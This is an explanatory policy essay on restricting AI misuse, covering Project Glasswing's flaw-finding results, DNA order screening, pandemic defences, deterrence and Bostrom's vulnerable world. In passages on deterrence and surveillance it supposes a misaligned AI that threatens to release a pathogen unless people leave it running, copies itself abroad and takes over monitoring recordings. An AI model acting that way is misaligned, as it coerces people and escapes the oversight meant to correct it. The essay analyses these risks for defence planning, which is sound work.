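Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff": nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

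- the value ratio: the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use;
- the targetedness ratio: the percentage of that harm that the restriction prevents, divided by the percentage of legitimate value that it destroys.

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage.

Suppose a model's cybersecurity help is worth $100 million a year to legitimate users and misuse of it does $10 million of harm, which makes the value ratio 0.1. The table shows how four invented restrictions would perform.

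| Restriction | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Targetedness ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter | 60% | 3% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Blunt filter | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Blunt filter, with exemptions for vetted defenders | 75% | 5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Blunt filter, when attackers can easily switch to another model | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.1 |

The last row shows the critics' case, in which a restriction greatly weakens the defenders but barely affects the attackers. Defenders can switch models too, and if they did so as easily as attackers, they would lose only 5% and the product would return to 0.4. So the critics have to show that attackers find substitutes more easily. That is plausible for criminals who log in with stolen credentials, since a hospital would not use stolen credentials. It is less plausible for open-weight models, which a hospital can also download, although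 it may lack the staff or permission to run them.

The size of the potential harm can matter more than the quality of the filter. If misuse threatened $1 billion of harm instead of $10 million, every product in the table would be a hundred times as large, and even the restriction in the last row would be worthwhile. A blunt restriction is therefore easier to justify for pandemics than for ordinary hacking.

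Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that limit the damage or punish the offender, because these can depend on how someone used a model. They favour restricting capabilities when those measures are not enough, the harm is large and the restriction can be precisely targeted. They think chemical weapons meet these conditions. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could also propose large numbers of toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through their owners' servers, with filters for the most toxic results, an approval process for scientists who work on countermeasures, and a record of who received what. They add that checks on companies that make chemicals to order are probably even more important.

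Restriction is harder to aim in cybersecurity, where professionals and criminals often need the same answers.

### Do biology and infrastructure favour the attacker?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and limit its spread if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider the choice debatable if the technology favours attackers but the harm would stay local.

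They think that biology and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, both favour the attacker. A pathogen multiplies by itself and can do great damage before anyone develops a treatment. Infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", where known flaws stay open for years or even decades. Some systems cannot stop running while engineers install an update. Others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, or need an old version to work with other equipment. The operator has to find and close every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

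Hendrycks and colleagues also mention the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American Cold War project to intercept nuclear missiles. Despite heavy investment, it never produced a reliable defense.

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Corsi, Kilian and Mallah likewise think that attacking is often easier, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they regard AI as neutral, and expect it to favour attackers in some fields and defenders in others. They also warn that restricting access can limit the spread of defensive uses.

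People who want wide access have several replies. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued in 2019 that researchers need dangerous tools to expose and guard against malicious uses. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. Another argument is that if only a few companies and governments can use the best models, they gain power over everyone else, and outsiders get less warning of what AI can do.

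Software defenders can offset the attacker's advantage of needing only one flaw, because a program has a limited number of flaws and every repair leaves fewer to find. A defender with a better model than the attacker may therefore find most of the flaws the attacker would have found. Anderljung and Hazell note that if programmers can write code without vulnerabilities, a defender could eventually become invulnerable with enough effort.

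This answer does not work for biology. Nobody can remove the human body's weaknesses one by one, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. Wide access to a model with a virologist's skill would help some people develop treatments, but those treatments would reach patients much more slowly than a software update reaches a computer.

Giving defenders better AI only partly protects computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, can resist attack well. A browser's maker can repair a flaw once and send the repair to everyone. A water company may learn of a flaw on the same day and leave it open for ten years because the pumps have to keep running. A better model for finding flaws would help an attacker at once but would not solve the water company's problem.

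### Giving defenders a head start

A common compromise is to let vetted defenders use a dangerous model before the public can. The largest trial with published results is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI has similar schemes called Trusted Access and Daybreak (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

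Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after about a month that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity.

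Progress was much slower on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table combines Anthropic's first report, the count Coopersmith (2026) copied in May from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the count Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
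|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog grew. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and completed about three repairs a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the flaws they already know about. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs.

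Outside checks have been less favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 that the company claims. But the ledger is incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is not disinterested, but others can examine the public records it used.

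VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that defenders succeeded, because a flaw they find and repair first is less useful to attackers.

Many of the flaws may be less serious than Claude rated them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, others were discovering the same flaws independently, so attackers might have found some of them too.

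### Complaints about the programme

Some of the strongest complaints come from the volunteers the programme was meant to help. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they had no time to write fixes. In October, the company introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. He judged that 19 of the first 34 were not security flaws and that six were minor. The other nine still awaited a decision.

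That is a poor result compared with the company's claim that security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because those firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer would never think it worth fixing. Either way, Stenberg had to check the reported flaws.

Outsiders also object that they cannot test the company's claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If Mythos is no better, defenders outside the programme lost little, but the restriction also kept little from attackers. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. This is some evidence against Schneier's view, although carrying out an attack is not the same skill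 as finding flaws in code.

The programme expanded in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), adding 150 organisations according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that need protection. The rest benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they cannot use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

Defenders still have publicly available models, which may be enough for much of the work. According to Anthropic, companies used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 software flaws in three weeks. That is over three times the number of open-source repairs Anthropic had counted by November. The companies were faster largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Who repairs the flaws seems to matter at least as much as which model finds them.

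### Is the head start long enough?

Repairs can be quick. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. An executive at the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies then take over 40 days to install a critical repair, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Together, the two steps take about two months, well under the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag on cyber tasks, according to AISI.

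Most of the delay comes before the repair, while a flaw waits for someone to check and report it. By early November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. If the usual lag applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, when most of those findings had not reached the people who could act on them. The head start gave Mozilla enough time for repairs, but many volunteers needed longer.

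Either a longer restriction or more help would give the volunteers more time. TechTarget describes a $5 billion project by Red Hat and IBM, with 20,000 engineers, to find flaws and distribute tested repairs. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, which can fund repairs, ways to automate them, and new designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

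Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, as the test with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed. A head start therefore works best if users install repairs almost as soon as they appear. A few extra months make little difference for industrial systems that go unrepaired for years. Their operators gain more from measures such as stronger login checks and good records of network activity, which don't depend on a particular repair or require a frontier model.

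### Which defences lose most?

Restrictions weaken defenders most in cybersecurity, especially where software makers can update their products quickly. AI can help defenders protect such software within weeks, but too many people need that help to vet them one by one. The restrictions mainly hurt small companies, public bodies and volunteers, since the largest software makers can usually get vetted access. The harm would be much greater if AI companies also withheld their ordinary models, which already find and repair many flaws.

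Restrictions could also seriously weaken protection against misaligned AI, because outside researchers have to study powerful models to find out how they misbehave. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics lose access to frontier models, society will be less able to scrutinise them. A company that keeps its best model private but uses it for its own research creates the same problem. Researchers are few enough to vet, so companies could avoid most of this harm by giving vetted researchers access.

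In biology, restrictions can seriously hinder individual scientists, as when a filter blocks work on a new medicine. But most people who develop vaccines and treatments belong to institutions that can vouch for them, and much of the protection against a pandemic comes from physical measures that don't require a frontier model. A vetting scheme that approved scientists quickly would preserve most of AI's value for defense while keeping restricted AI help from the general public.

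Restricting access to AI weakens defenders least in the case of nuclear weapons. Knowing how to enrich uranium does almost nothing to protect a city from a bomb, so defenders lose very little when a model refuses to explain it.

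## What protects against actors whom no restriction stops?

Some attackers will get around any restriction on AI, and others, such as a government with its own weapons institutes, may not need the restricted AI. Governments can still prepare for attacks from either group, control the materials that weapons require, or threaten the attackers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has even considered watching everybody all the time.

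### Preparing while there is time

Once a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do when similar models spread. Toner wants them to use the time before that happens, the adaptation buffer, to prepare for that danger. Against cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, helping them change their security, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Against pandemics, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

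The buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming and ends when it is widely available. Modest controls lengthen it by delaying the end. Toner supports the current practice, in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer because they make it start earlier, so Toner values trials that measure how much AI helps novices. If forecasters saw a capability coming a year before it reached the frontier, a four-month buffer would become a sixteen-month one.

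Governments would need the extra year. The White House published a policy on DNA screening in November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy will not apply in full until October 2027. The delay from the deadline to full application is 26 months, several times as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models.

Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 suggests that closed models can now give such help. If open-weight models catch up in biology as fast as they do in general ability, the buffer has only months left.

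Toner admits that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly. Society might then face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that nobody can control, and she is pessimistic about our chances. Even a single threat could arrive before defenses are ready, for example if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already on the internet much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators find it too hard to change their systems. She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to block access permanently.

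She does not offer the buffer as an answer to AI takeover. Some of the preparations would help anyway, since a power grid that resists human hackers is also harder for an AI to shut down. But the preparations depend on people remaining in charge and being able to keep adapting.

### Checking DNA orders

Making a pathogen requires physical material as well as instructions. Biologists often order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between having biological know-how on a computer and being able to use it.

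Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a terrorist got advice from a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. A misaligned AI would face screening too, because it would have to order DNA or find someone to do so. A rogue state can avoid screening more easily, by ordering through a respectable institute or making DNA itself.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. The November policy only partly does this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software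 verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

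The largest gap is that private laboratories and individuals that take no federal funds may buy from uncertified suppliers. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Until one passes, a later president could rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

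Biologists have welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but see gaps in them, 王 reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the rules will make misuse harder, but that some key terms are vague and a determined buyer might still get round the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't cover the many synthesisers laboratories already own, or ways of altering organisms without ordering DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals.

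Other countries have their own screening rules or none. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, find that no binding global standard requires every supplier to screen, so the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss screening in their AI talks. They might agree more easily on screening than on AI itself, because screening places almost no burden on AI developers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that many foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if they have to screen in order to sell to American customers.

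Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could slip past it in computer tests. They had not shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the *Science* paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This is how Toner intends the adaptation buffer to work, but someone has to pay for future fixes.

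*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the funding organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Someone who placed the same order with three randomly chosen suppliers would then have a 63% chance that at least one filled it, but a 98% chance that at least one caught it. Much of the protection therefore comes from reporting orders as well as refusing them, so that the police can find the buyer before he has made anything. Monrad and her co-authors also want to keep it unclear which suppliers are lax, because a buyer who knew could order only from those.

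### A defence against any pathogen

Vaccines and drugs are the traditional response to a released pathogen, but a clever attacker can design one that evades known vaccines and drugs. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues have proposed a plan that does not depend on guessing what the attacker will make. *The four pillars* explains that any pathogen has to enter a human body to harm it, and has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe. Physical barriers and broad detection exploit these constraints, whether the pathogen came from a cult, a government, an AI or a laboratory accident.

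The plan has four parts. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the fourth is ready.

| Part | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most critical workers can get a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the United States |
| Hardened buildings | Ordinary people can make a building safe within two weeks, using materials at hand | $5–10 million a year, for research and a guidebook |
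| Detection | The world notices any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most people | Under about $100 million a year to begin with |
| Medical countermeasures | Scientists develop a treatment or vaccine once they know the pathogen | No estimate |

*The four pillars* estimates that the first three parts might be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. For comparison, Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence.

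The equipment is mainly elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber or silicone masks that seal well against the face. They protect the lungs, which are much harder to protect than the skin or the water supply. A typical one costs less than $50, works for six months without new filters and lasts at least ten years in storage. It filters out about 99% of particles. If two people wear masks that also filter the air they breathe out, only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles.

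People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. During an ordinary pandemic they could do so safely at home, away from others. But mirror bacteria might persist in soil and dust, so buildings would need filtered air, and perhaps ultraviolet light or a disinfecting vapour. Hospitals already keep patients without working immune systems alive this way. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their citizens, but these would hold only about 0.2% of the world's population.

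Detection matters most for a disease that spreads silently, as HIV did for decades. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage and look for anything new. Suppose the number of infections doubles every three days. If laboratories detect the disease when 0.1% of people have caught it, about 27 days remain before half the population has. If they detect it at 1%, the level that one American programme hoped to reach by the end of 2025, 17 days remain. Detecting a disease when a tenth as many people have it takes roughly ten times as much sampling, so earlier warnings quickly become expensive.

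No vaccine would be ready in 27 days. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international effort aims to cut this to 100 days. Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. The masks would have to protect people until a vaccine was ready.

#### Does biology favour the attacker after all?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that biology favours the attacker. Snyder-Beattie agrees that defence costs more, and estimates that a national stockpile of vaccine costs at least a thousand times as much as making the virus it protects against. But he treats cost and effectiveness as separate questions. A rich society can afford to spend far more than its attacker if the defence works. A filter stops a particle however cleverly somebody designed it, whereas no affordable amount of spending reliably stops a large nuclear attack.

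Most of the plan has yet to be carried out, however, and its largest weakness is probably human error. An outbreak shrinks only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect ten, and nobody catches the disease when both people wear masks, then both must be masked in more than 90% of the contacts that would have spread it. Once masks are good enough, wearing them all day matters more than improving the filter. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be careful if infection means near-certain death. They may be less careful with a disease that kills one patient in fifty, which could still kill millions.

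An attacker might also combine weapons. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, and Snyder-Beattie concedes that his plan could not cope with that. A misaligned AI might add cyberattacks or drones to stop people from reaching the stockpiles or keeping the power on. Mirror bacteria could destroy crops while people sheltered indoors. The plan does nothing against an attack that uses no pathogen.

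Its cost estimates also cover mainly the United States. The forum post *Will the biosecurity interventions succeed in a resource ...*, written from Nigeria, accepts the principle but asks supporters to test each measure against local institutions, infrastructure, incomes and customs. A plan that relies on home deliveries and spare building materials may fail where people have neither. Such a failure would hurt rich countries too, because making vaccines requires parts from all over the world.

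The sums are small for a government, but few governments have acted. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order for the respirators, from the US Department of Defense. Other American biodefence spending may fall. According to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of ...*, a Trump administration budget request would cut $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished vaccines and drugs, and halve the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress does not have to grant the request.

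### When do threats work?

Another way to stop an attack is to make the attacker expect to lose by it. Let *B* be what he hopes to gain, *P* how much the punishment would hurt him, and *a* the chance that it follows. If he weighs consequences, a threat deters him when:

*a* × *P* > *B*

Retaliation deters rogue states from using nuclear weapons because a government that values its survival has much to lose from it, so *P* is large, and everyone can usually see who launched a missile, so *a* is high. The secret release of a pathogen is harder to deter. If investigators would identify the culprit only half the time, the attacker must stand to lose more than twice as much from the punishment as they would gain from the attack.

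Identifying who is responsible for a biological release can be very hard. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators later had to map where the victims had been to show that they were downwind of the military plant. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, says that identification methods have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next attack. The commission also warns that AI could design agents that defeat those methods.

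Threats work poorly on doomsday cults and on groups without territory, because *P* is small. Governments can still threaten those who support such a group, including any state that shelters it and suppliers who fear prison.

*P* may also be small for a misaligned AI if it expects its developer to replace it soon anyway or has copies elsewhere that would carry on. Governments have never had to deter such an opponent and don't know what it would value.

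Defences can discourage an attack by lowering *B* instead. Snyder-Beattie thinks his plan might make biological weapons less attractive to a future AI. An AI could threaten to release a pathogen unless people left it running, but the threat would be much weaker against a population with good masks. The same reasoning applies to a pariah state that wants a doomsday weapon. It applies less well to fanatics, since Aum Shinrikyo kept trying biological weapons after repeated failures.

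#### Sabotaging dangerous AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring the building of powerful AI rather than the use of weapons. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Toner describes it as their paper's main contribution, separate from the restrictions they propose against terrorists.

If one great power tries to build an AI far more capable than anyone else's, its rivals have two reasons to stop it. It may become able to dominate them, or it may lose control of the AI and harm them as much as itself. The rivals could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training, attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre. If each side knows that the others can and would do this, none gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers are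 already in roughly this position. To make the position more stable, they want governments to state clearly which projects would provoke which response, and to build large data centres away from cities.

Unlike the other threats, the threat of sabotage could help against misaligned AI, because it might stop a reckless project before the system exists. It could also work on a rogue state that was training its own frontier model, if the state's data centre were large enough to find. A terrorist who runs a downloaded model has no project worth sabotaging. The threat would also do little against an AI that has already copied itself to computers in many countries.

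Even among great powers, the threat works only if rivals can tell how advanced a project is. Satellite images of a data centre don't show what is running inside it, and a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could wait too long or attack a harmless project. The victim might treat the attack as the start of a war, and both sides might have nuclear weapons. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about the raid on Osirak, sabotage can also make a government more determined to finish its programme.

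### Bostrom's vulnerable world

All these measures leave some chance that a determined attacker succeeds. Bostrom asked in 2019 what would follow if a technology made that chance unacceptably high. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck.

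Humanity has been lucky that nuclear weapons need material that is hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. In that world, banning the knowledge would not work for long, and among billions of people at least a few would want to use it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary widely.

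The hypothesis covers more than terrorism. In the "easy nukes" case, small groups gain the power of mass destruction. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, powerful states gain it and each has a reason to attack first. A weapon that could disarm a nuclear rival would create this danger.

Bostrom considers four remedies: slowing or steering technological development, changing the range of motives people have, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Restricting AI is an example of the first. He doubts that stopping technological progress altogether is possible or desirable, and nobody knows how to remove every murderous motive from billions of people. For the worst cases, that leaves policing to address the danger from individuals and small groups, and global governance to address the danger from states.

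Policing would have to catch nearly every attacker before they acted. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for signs of danger, and officers step in within minutes. Global governance would need the power to stop any country, even the strongest, from building or using the technology.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. He acknowledges that such surveillance and global power could serve a tyrant and says the subject needs more analysis before anyone draws firm policy conclusions.

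Critics think the remedies could be worse than the danger. The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that universal surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalizing harmless conduct, and might make both easier. The economist Robin Hanson worries that if strong global governance went wrong, no rival system would be left to show a better way or to resist. A body that could watch everyone and overrule every state would also hold something close to a weapon of dominance. Toner, who thinks that even long-term nonproliferation of AI would threaten freedom, is alarmed that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance, and asks those who don't want it to say so.

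Mass surveillance would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are preparing a catastrophic attack, and a monitoring system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 990 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, so officers would have to investigate roughly 800 innocent people for every attacker they found. It would also miss ten attackers, any one of whom might cause a catastrophe.

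Surveillance would not reliably stop a misaligned AI either. Watching people could expose those who did physical work for the AI, but not the AI itself, which would be running in a data centre. If governments used AI to watch the recordings, a misaligned system might even end up in charge of those recordings.

Bostrom also recommends a milder approach called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. Snyder-Beattie's plan follows this approach. If good masks and clean air could contain any pathogen, an engineered virus would no longer devastate civilisation by default, and the case for watching everyone would lose one of its strongest examples.
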